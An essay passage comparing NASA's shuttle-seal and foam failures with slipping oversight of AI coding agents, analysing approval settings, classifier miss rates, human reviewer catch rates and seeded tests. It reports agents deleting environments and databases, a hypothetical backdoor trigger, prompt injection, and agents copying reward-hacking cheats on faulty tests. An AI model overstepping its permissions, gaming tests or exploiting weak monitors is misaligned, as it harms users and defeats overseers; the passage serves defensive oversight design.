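| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | Why the flights continued |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Thiokol blamed holes in the protective putty and tested new ways to apply it |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged a primary ring in each booster | Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in the laboratory |
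| January 1985, with the rings at 53°F | Gas had got past primary rings, and a backup ring showed the effects of heat for the first time | Thiokol concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup had lost 0.032 inches | NASA blamed a weak leak test and relied on a stronger one |

After the 1984 calculation, damage that nobody had planned for counted as within a limit. The margin was only about 5%, and the calculation assumed that the primary ring would seal. In April 1985 a primary ring failed to seal and lost nearly twice the calculated maximum.

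Marshall then imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until someone had fixed the problem or shown that it wouldn't recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters there, waived the constraint for each of the six flights before Challenger's last. He did so because he believed the old leak test had missed a ring that couldn't seal and the stronger test would catch it. But the stronger test also blew holes in the putty, which gave gas a path to the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure, the share of flights with damage or leakage at the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 88%. Both NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could contribute to the damage.

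A member of the commission suggested that NASA had loosened its criteria for flying as the damage got worse, and Mulloy agreed that this was true for the ring that never sealed.

### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected temperatures in the low 20s Fahrenheit overnight. On a call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. The Presidential Commission heard that George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by this advice but wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer. One executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its objection.

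Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove that, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest against launching, had no figures for how much the cold would slow the seals. Someone on the call also pointed out that gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

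The managers looked for a link with temperature only among the flights that had damage, and saw none. The commission included the undamaged flights and found a clear pattern. At the joints between segments, all four flights at 63°F or below had heat damage or leakage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. A company that studies only its agents' failures can make the same mistake. If half of an agent's harmful deletions happen overnight, the company may see nothing unusual unless it also knows that only a tenth of all the agent's deletions happen then.

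### People who followed the rules

According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, NASA managers and engineers followed the rules rather than breaking them to keep to a schedule, and so believed they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. NASA did stop flights for problems it considered clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. But every mission produced anomalies in many parts of the shuttle, so damaged rings didn't stand out.

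The evidence also arrived in a form that was easy to explain away:

- Mixed signals. After a flight with damage came one with little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. A team might draw the same conclusion from two quiet weeks after an agent deletes the wrong branch.
- Weak signals. The worst cases came from such unusual conditions that a repeat seemed unlikely, as when an agent misreads an oddly named branch.
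- Routine signals. Damage became so common that people took it as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted. Programmers may similarly get used to restoring a branch or two after each cleanup.

A decision that turns out well becomes a precedent for the next one. Newcomers who object may give in when they learn the reasoning and hear that "this is the way we do it here."

NASA had four levels of open, adversarial review before each flight. The reviewers still approved the flights because at each level they depended on the booster group's own analysis. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure can hide how serious a problem is even when nobody is concealing anything. Her claim that everyone at NASA knew about the ring damage and its history may be too strong. Headquarters received a detailed briefing in August 1985, but the senior managers responsible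 for the launch had not heard about the constraint or the six waivers.

Some people also no longer believed the risk was acceptable. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Thiokol's management in writing that the same failure in a joint between segments could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. He told the commission that he had said so, but "not to the right people."

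### The same pattern in Columbia

After the accident, NASA transferred some of the managers responsible, and others retired early. It kept better records of anomalies and let engineers take part in every level of review. In February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, with its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the left wing.

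Foam had been coming off the space shuttle's fuel tank for years before the Columbia accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) says this may have happened on every mission, and that the part of the tank that shed foam on Columbia's last flight had also done so on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence. NASA saw the foam hit Columbia in launch videos on the second day of the flight. AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, a guide for chemical engineers, says that managers could not be convinced of the danger, so nobody made a formal effort to check the shuttle. Days after the accident, the program manager told reporters "We were comfortable with it" and still doubted that foam was the cause.

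Replacing the people had not prevented a second accident, which supports Vaughan's view that the cause lay in how the organization worked. But NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) points out that she largely wrote the chapter of the board's report comparing the two accidents, so the report doesn't independently confirm her theory. Both histories also start from a disaster and work backwards. Shuttles flew with many anomalies that never caused a disaster, so we can't tell from these cases how often accepting an anomaly is a mistake.

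### No attacks so far

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that the same thing is happening with AI agents. An AI model's output is unreliable, and an attacker can influence it through prompt injection, so other software should check it before it has any effect. Rehberger says that companies increasingly let agents take consequential actions without such checks. Usually nothing bad happens, and companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. They then relax further, and "temporary" shortcuts become normal practice.

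His examples include agents that formatted hard drives and wiped a live database. These show that agents fail, but not that any company became less careful over time. We would need to compare a company's earlier and later rules and settings to establish that.

The argument about attackers is stronger. Unlike a rubber ring, an attacker can wait until agents have access to something worth stealing. Rehberger imagines someone hiding a trigger in a model that makes it misbehave only on certain days. Many companies use the same few models, so all of them could have clean records until the first of those days. Willison, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short commentary on the post, wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes harm that makes headlines.

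Even without an attacker, a run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. NASA flew 24 shuttle missions without losing one before Challenger's last flight. If every flight had carried a 3% risk of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 48% chance of completing all 24 safely. An agent that ruins a shared branch in one cleanup out of 100 has about a 60% chance of completing 50 cleanups without ruining one.

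### What experienced users do

If Rehberger is right, we would expect people to check agents less the longer they use them without trouble. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined this among Claude Code users. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users.

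In August 2026 Anthropic published further figures:

| Users or sessions | Share |
|---|---|
| Active users of the command-line version who had created a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt | 49.5% |
| Those with a rule allowing any shell command | 5% |
| Others with a rule allowing a whole programming language, such as Python | 43% |
| Users who had turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
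| Interactive sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |

The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic explains the February figures as a change in how experienced users supervise the agent. A new user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt, whereas an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people are learning where checks matter. Claude Code users reject plans more readily than single actions, which fits this explanation. Some of the change may also come from people adjusting the software to their preferences, because at the time it asked for approval of every action by default. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have been comfortable with autonomy from the start.

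The extra interruptions may not make up for the lost approvals. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in another 17% of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A correction may well prevent harm, but a higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean that users catch a larger share of misbehavior. Users also can't interrupt a branch deletion in time if it takes only a second.

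The allow-rules are harder to explain as learning. A rule that allows any Python program would let an agent delete files with a short script, so Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. Nearly all users who had created a rule had one this broad. People who had learned which commands were safe would presumably have written narrower ones. Some users may have been working on machines where an agent could do no damage, in which case a broad rule is reasonable.

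### Telling learning from drift

These figures fit both readings because they record what users allowed, not why. Suppose two programmers each stop requiring approval for branch deletions. One looked through the agent's last 200 deletions, found that the only two mistakes involved the shared server, and lifted the requirement only for branches on their own machine. The other lifted it because nobody had complained. Both changes would look the same in the usage data, but only the first is based on measured failures.

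Measurement alone isn't enough, though. NASA and Thiokol measured the damage after nearly every flight, ran laboratory tests and calculated a maximum. Their measurements had three weaknesses that a team can look for in its own:

- They covered the wrong conditions. The 1984 limit applied only if the primary ring sealed, and no earlier flight had been as cold as Challenger's last one. Results from a sandbox likewise say little about a live server.
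- The limit followed the results. A team should write down how many failures it will tolerate before it counts them.
- No result would have ended the exception. When damage exceeded the calculated maximum, flights continued with a new justification.

Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default does better on this test than a typical user's allow-rule. Before relaxing manual approval, Anthropic compared the classifier with people, including the 1,053 testers who caught few dangerous commands. It also had the safety company Apollo Research attack the classifier, and reported that the classifier missed 12% of attacks before improvements and 7% after. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate for ordinary work, so a customer who adopts auto mode still needs to look at the failures in its own use.

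### A reported outage at Amazon

A disputed outage at Amazon shows how hard it can be to tell from outside whether standards slipped. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had caused an interruption to its cloud services in December 2025. The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The newspaper also reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had decided to "delete and re-create the environment," according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

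Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role whose permissions were too broad, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also calls the report of a second incident "entirely false." A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says Kiro asks for authorization by default and users decide which actions it can take.

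Both explanations could be true. A person may have given the role too much access, and the agent may then have chosen to use it for something drastic. Amazon sells the agent, so it has a reason to stress the first explanation, but it is right that tighter access would have prevented the damage whether a person or the agent issued the commands.

Afterwards Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, so at least some people could previously get that access without a colleague's approval. Amazon may never have had a rule for people to ignore, so this isn't evidence of normalization of deviance. Amazon's statement doesn't cover how long the role had been too broad, whether anyone had noticed, or how many similar roles existed, all of which an investigator would want to know. The company does say that it reviews incidents whether or not they affect customers, a good habit that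 fits the preoccupation with failure in high reliability organizations.

### Agents that copy accepted shortcuts

Standards can slip among agents too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions were not to write code just to pass the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. In many experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled with whether the system had accepted each one.

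Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time in the first experiment. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When a line of text said that an audit had later reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% without that line. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats also cheated.

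The timing of warnings mattered a lot. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record said the cheat was accepted.

The parallel with NASA has limits. An accepted cheat showed other agents working code as well as suggesting that cheating was allowed, so some may have copied it just because it worked. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most of the agents used the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, if a reviewer accepts a shortcut in work that other agents will read, those agents may copy it. Vaid recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether deleting rejected cheats from the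 record would stop them from spreading.

### Warning signs

Most of the signs that NASA's standards were slipping were on paper before the launch. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Warning sign | At NASA | On a team running agents |
|---|---|---|
| The limit moves after someone exceeds it | Flights continued after a ring lost nearly twice the calculated maximum | An agent may change five shared files per task, changes nine, and the team raises the limit to ten |
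| Renewing an exception becomes routine | Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times in a row | A "temporary" permission is in its fourth month |
| Staff close a problem that nobody has fixed | Five days before the launch, staff recorded the ring damage as closed | Someone closes a report about lost branches because it is old |
| Objectors have to prove that harm will follow | Thiokol couldn't prove that the rings would fail | A programmer has to show that an agent will cause damage before a manager restores a prompt |
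| Those who accept the risk don't know about the exception | Senior managers had not heard about the waivers | The owner of a server doesn't know which agents can delete from it |

Mulloy called the closure an error by the people who ran the tracking system. But Thiokol had requested it while a team was still working on a solution. Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who wrote the request, told the commission he did so because he was asked to.

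A single sign of drift is a reason to ask for the team's evidence, but it isn't proof that standards have slipped. The team may have good evidence for raising a limit, and some old reports deserve to be closed.

### Reviewing exceptions

An exception is any setting or decision that gives an agent more freedom than the organization's normal rules allow. These accumulate in individual users' settings, where nobody else sees them. A regular review could work as follows:

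1. Collect the exceptions from the software itself. People forget rules they created months ago, so someone should read the settings files and access lists, and count the sessions that started with prompts off.
2. Write down the worst thing each exception allows. For a rule that allows any Python program, this is roughly anything the user could do on that machine.
3. Ask what failures people have measured. The answer should say how many actions somebody checked, how many were harmful and whether the conditions were the same as now. "No problems so far" counts only if someone looked.
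4. Make whoever wants to keep the exception argue for it. If they can't show that it is safe enough, the normal rule returns. Nobody should have to prove that it will cause harm.
5. Set an end date and a limit in advance. For example, a team could let an agent delete shared branches without approval for 30 days and end the permission early if it deletes one that somebody needed. A renewal should require new evidence.
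6. Tell the people who would bear the damage, such as the owner of the server, and give them the power to refuse.

Someone who didn't grant the exception should make the decision. After Columbia, NASA created an engineering and safety center to recheck recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless. Vaughan questioned whether the center would have enough influence to overturn long-accepted judgments while the pressure to launch continued. A reviewer whose manager wants the agents to work faster would face the same difficulty, so the reviewer should report to someone else.

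The review can itself become a formality, as NASA's four levels of review did. To guard against this, the reviewer should pick a few exceptions each time and read the agents' original records of how they were used, instead of relying on the team's summary. A large company may have thousands of allow-rules and can't examine them all this closely. It could cancel the broadest ones automatically, let people request them again with a reason, and save the full procedure for exceptions that let an agent do something nobody can undo.

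## Testing the arrangement and deciding how far to rely on it

A company that puts an automated check in front of its reviewers needs to know their conditional catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions they catch after the check has missed them. This rate can be much lower than their ordinary catch rate, because an action that gets past a good automated check may also look harmless to a person.

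### What people caught after the classifier failed

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers allows a rough estimate, because auto mode's classifier judged the same dangerous commands as the testers. Together, the totals that Anthropic published give this breakdown:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
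| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5% (95% confidence interval roughly 2% to 11%). They blocked about 15% of the commands the classifier had also blocked.

If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, but they blocked 6. Chance alone would produce a shortfall this large less than 1% of the time, so some commands probably misled both. Adding a tester to the classifier would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% to 10.4%, which means blocking one more of every 175 dangerous commands.

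The 5% is a starting point for a company with no data of its own. The testers and the classifier judged the commands separately, and a reviewer who knows that an action has already passed a check may look less carefully. But a programmer who knows which branches colleagues still need could do better than the testers on the commands that a classifier gets wrong. The interval may also be too narrow, because if the testers saw only a few different commands, the 116 misses could mostly be repeats of one or two.

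### Why safety engineers don't simply multiply

Engineers at chemical plants often estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the failure rates of successive safeguards, which works only if the safeguards fail independently. In a presentation on this method, the Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns that independence is hard to demonstrate for a human operator, who often both runs the process and guards against its failures. A programmer who tells an agent to "clean up old branches" and then approves its commands also has both jobs. If they have forgotten that colleagues use some of the branches, they will make the same mistake in the request and in the review.

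The regulator, HSE, says that designers typically assume an operator in a well-designed system will fail to act correctly one time in ten. A rate of one in 100 may be achievable with monitoring and exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, HSE expects stricter management of any alarm that a plant relies on to cut risk by more than a factor of ten.

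These are poor benchmarks for a human backstop. A plant operator responds to an alarm and should have a simple written procedure for doing so, but nothing alerts a reviewer to the failures the classifier missed. A company that assumes its reviewers will catch 90% of those failures is therefore assuming the reliability of a well-designed alarm system that it hasn't provided.

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* describes a safeguard that deserves credit in this kind of calculation as specific, auditable, independent and dependable. For a human reviewer, that could mean a named type of failure to look for, a record of each decision, information that doesn't come from the agent, and a measured catch rate. An informal expectation that the team will keep an eye on the agent meets none of these criteria.

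### A calculation for one team

The number of harmful actions that get past both the automated check and the reviewers is the product of four numbers:

actions × share that are harmful × share of those the check misses × (1 − conditional catch rate)

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one engineer who had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. Ten people working at that pace would run several hundred sessions a week. Suppose 5,000 of their agents' actions reach the automated check each week, and one in 500 of those is harmful. That gives ten harmful actions a week. The one in 500 is a guess, because no study gives a good figure for ordinary work.

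In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of real overreach and blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At those rates, in a week with about 5,000 actions, ten of them harmful, it would stop about eight of the harmful actions and block about 20 harmless ones. Suppose a person then reviews every action the classifier allows, spends 20 seconds on each, catches 5% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones. The review would take 28 hours a week and catch one harmful action about every 12 weeks.

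The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Harmful actions that get through per week | Hours of review per week | Harmless actions refused per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 28 | 70 |
| Half as many actions | 0.8 | 14 | 35 |
| Harmful actions half as common | 0.8 | 28 | 70 |
| Automated check misses half as many | 0.8 | 28 | 70 |
| People catch 10% instead of 5% | 1.5 | 28 | 70 |
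| People catch 50% | 0.9 | 28 | 70 |
| People take 40 seconds, with no better results | 1.6 | 55 | 70 |
| People wrongly refuse half as many | 1.6 | 28 | 45 |
| No human review | 1.7 | 0 | 20 |

The harm halves if the team halves the number of actions, the share of actions that are harmful, or the check's miss rate. Doubling the reviewers' catch rate from 5% to 10% reduces the harm by only about 5%. The team would have to raise that rate to about 53% to halve the harm through better reviewing alone. The same five-point gain would reduce the harm by a larger proportion if reviewers were already good, because going from 90% to 95% would halve what they miss.

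The share of agent actions that are harmful matters as much as anything else and is the hardest number to find. A team could estimate it by reading a random sample of the agents' records, but finding no harm in 1,500 actions wouldn't rule out a rate of one in 500.

Counting blocks doesn't help much either. The engineer's team found that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that the classifier is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4% and 25 checked actions per session, almost 10% of sessions would include a block even if no action were harmful.

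The automated check's 17% miss rate is uncertain too. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a short summary of an outside test, reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, or 70% when counting only the kinds of action that the classifier reviews. The testers deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so these rates won't apply to most work, but they may be closer to the truth for a request as vague as "clean up old branches." For the team in the example, a 70% miss rate would mean nearly seven harmful actions getting through each week.

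The team could also have its reviewers look at only the 100 actions a week that could do the most damage, which would take five hours at three minutes each. If half of the harmful actions that the check missed are in that group and the reviewers catch half of those, they will stop five times as many as the 28-hour review did. Even if they caught only 10% of the harmful actions in that group, they would stop as many as before in less than a fifth of the time. The main risk is choosing the wrong 100, since nobody would see the rest.

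### How much one reviewer can handle

Reviewing fewer actions may also help people stay alert. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the June 2026 paper arguing that reviewing everything can be less safe than reviewing less, explores this with a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% by the 45th review and eventually levelling off at 20%.

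An AI model in the simulation scores 125 agent actions for risk, and the riskier ones go to the reviewer. Sending too few lets dangerous actions run unreviewed, while sending too many wears the reviewer out.

| Reviews before the reviewer starts to tire | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
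|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The paper models human reviewers instead of studying real ones, and it acknowledges that its result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. Even the three reviewers whose disagreement over risk it measured were AI models playing roles. Two-thirds of the test actions needed approval or blocking, a far larger share than in ordinary work, so neither 64% nor 72% is a suitable target.

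Its least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If they did worse later because they were tired, shorter sessions might restore that rate. Catching many more would require giving reviewers better information or using different reviewers.

An attacker could also tire reviewers by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the reviewer saw 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless ones were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. When the reviewer saw only 26% of routine actions, the attack didn't succeed until there were about 100 harmless ones. If approval prompts suddenly multiply, pausing the agent to find out why is therefore safer than answering them faster.

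CASRA (2018), a Swiss research center for airport security, cites a study in which baggage screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. The EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that period. A company could start with a 20-minute limit for the staff who review its AI agents, then compare their catch rates early and late in a session.

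### Seeded tests

To compare catch rates, a company has to know which actions were harmful, including those that everyone missed. In a seeded test, the company places a harmless fake fault in real work, so it knows the fault is there, and records whether reviewers catch it. Many airports test baggage screeners this way. Their software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reports it, and gives the screener immediate feedback.

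Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a fake item to 2.9% of bags. Because some fakes are much easier to spot than others, a screener with only a few tests might score well by luck. Depending on the period, it took 93 to 189 tests per person to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. For scores that have consequences, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 tests.

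A company that only wants to know how well its reviewers do as a group needs fewer tests per person. The ranges below are at 95% confidence and assume that the tests resemble real failures.

| Seeded tests in total | Plausible catch rate if reviewers find half | Miss rate still possible if they find all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% to 70% | 14% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% | 6% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 3% |
| 300 | 44% to 56% | 1% |

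A team that reviews 100 actions a week and makes 3% of them fake would take about eight months to complete 100 tests. Giving each of five reviewers 100 tests would take more than three years, so a small team can test its arrangement as a whole but not rank its reviewers. Using a higher share of fakes would be quicker, but people find common targets more easily than rare ones, so the measured catch rate would be too high.

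The choice of fakes matters as much as the number. To measure the conditional catch rate, the tester should first run each candidate through the automated check and use only those it allows. Including fakes that the check would have blocked would likely inflate the rate, since people in Anthropic's data did almost three times as well on those. Past incidents and the near-miss log are good sources of fakes. The tester should also include some unusual but harmless actions to measure how often reviewers wrongly refuse them.

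Even good fakes tend to overstate performance. In covert tests at the airport, screeners found 79% of the real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle through security in their bags, but they found a larger share of the fake items. Buser and colleagues also cite a study in which screeners judged about a third of the fake images unrealistic. Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognize the images.

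Still, screeners who did better on the fake images also did better in the covert tests, so a company can use seeded tests to see whether its reviewers are getting better or worse. It should assume that the catch rate overstates how often they catch real misbehavior, and it should replace any test case that nearly everyone catches.

### Keeping the tests harmless and secret

In its experiment, Anthropic changed only the text of the approval prompt, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. A company can make its own tests safe by discarding the reviewer's answer to the fake prompt. Airport screeners who find a fake item have to inspect the bag again without it. Similarly, after a test, the reviewer should see the real action that the fake one replaced and decide whether to approve it.

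Planting faults in finished work takes more care. The tester should plant them in a separate copy that nobody can release, and keep a list of them. Someone other than the reviewer should confirm afterwards that each one is gone. Agents shouldn't have access to the copy, because they could repeat the faults elsewhere.

Staff should know that tests happen, but not when or in what form. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests of airport screeners run by local staff of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). When a contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had with the local testers. TSA officials suspected that local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret.

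A later report, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), compared local testers with a team from TSA headquarters that ran the same tests. At checkpoints, the headquarters team recorded lower detection rates in all three six-month periods GAO examined. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said staff often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. The exact rates are classified, so we can't tell how much secrecy matters.

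Another TSA office took more precautions. It didn't tell the airport's security director about the tests until just before they began, tested several checkpoints at the same time, and left after the first round because word would spread. It also excluded results from officers who had already seen the same item in a test. A company could have someone outside the team choose the tests, send each one to several reviewers on the same day, and then stop using it.

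Someone should also check that the tests are still running. The 2016 report found that almost 14% of airports had submitted no results from their fake X-ray images in 2013, partly because some new machines weren't compatible with the software, so airports had turned it off for an extended period. An approval tool could also lose its seeded tests in an update, and a manager who saw no failures might think the reviewers were doing well.

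### What human judgment may decide

Seeded tests measure how often staff miss misbehavior. How far a company relies on staff should also depend on how serious the harm from a miss could be and whether anyone could undo it.

| Possible harm | Someone could fully undo it | Nobody could fully undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, such as a few hours of lost work | A person may be the last check, before or after the action | A person may be the last check, but only before the action |
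| Serious, such as damage to customers or live systems | A person may only add to an automated check and a tested backup | The agent should lack the power to act |

A company should count damage as something it can undo only if somebody has recently practiced restoring the work, the agent can't reach the backup, and people are likely to notice the damage before the backup expires. If a company keeps backups for 30 days but usually takes 60 to discover a silent defect, it should treat the damage from such defects as permanent. Nobody can undo a leak of customer data, because the recipient may keep the data.

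A human backstop consists mostly of training and procedures, and safety engineers apply a similar rule to such measures when equipment is dangerous. AcqNotes' *Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures* reproduces a US military standard that says to avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment when a hazard could be catastrophic or critical.

Even good reviewers can't make the bottom-right cell safe. Suppose the automated check would let through two actions a year that could permanently destroy a company's customer records. Reviewers who caught 90% of them would still let one through every five years on average, and reviewers who caught 5% would let through almost two a year. The company would need about 300 seeded tests without a miss to support a claim that reviewers miss no more than one in 100, and real failures may be harder to spot than seeded ones.

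An agent that is no longer allowed to act can still do some of the work. For example, it can prepare a list of records to delete, and a person can then delete them using an account the agent can't access. The person should select the records from the system's own list, because pasting in the agent's command without reading it would bring back the original risk.

Making the harm reversible is often easier than finding better reviewers. If the team's server deletes branches immediately and nobody has copies, a careless request to "clean up old branches" could permanently destroy months of colleagues' work, so the agent should have no permission to delete them. If the server keeps deleted branches for 30 days and tells their owners, the same request moves to the bottom-left cell. The agent may then delete branches after an automated check and a human review, because if both missed a mistake,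 the team would usually lose only an afternoon.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers need suitable authority, time and records to control an agent, observe it and intervene in time. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords, demand a rerun, inspect the record of its steps or contest a result before anyone relies on it.

Passi and Singh also want organizations to set aside time, training and staff for oversight, rather than adding it to a full workload. In the example above, 100 careful reviews a week take five hours, so someone's schedule should include that time. HSE cites similar guidance that, for alarms people's safety depends on, the plant should state the workload and performance it expects of the operator and then verify them. If the number of agents doubles, the company should either double the review time or stop counting on the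 same catch rate.

For each decision, the reviewer needs to see the original request, the agent's earlier steps, and evidence from outside the agent about what the action will affect. The company should keep that material, the automated check's verdict, the reviewer's answer and how long the reviewer took, all where the agent can't change them. Without these records, nobody can tell whether a reviewer missed a warning or never received one. The vendor may own some of the records, so Passi and Singh advise companies to settle access to logs, how long the vendor keeps them and the right to an independent assessment before adopting an agent.

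The company should repeat the seeded tests whenever the agent, the automated check or the reviewers change. Before each round, it should write down the lowest catch rate it will accept and which permissions the agent will lose if reviewers fall below that rate.
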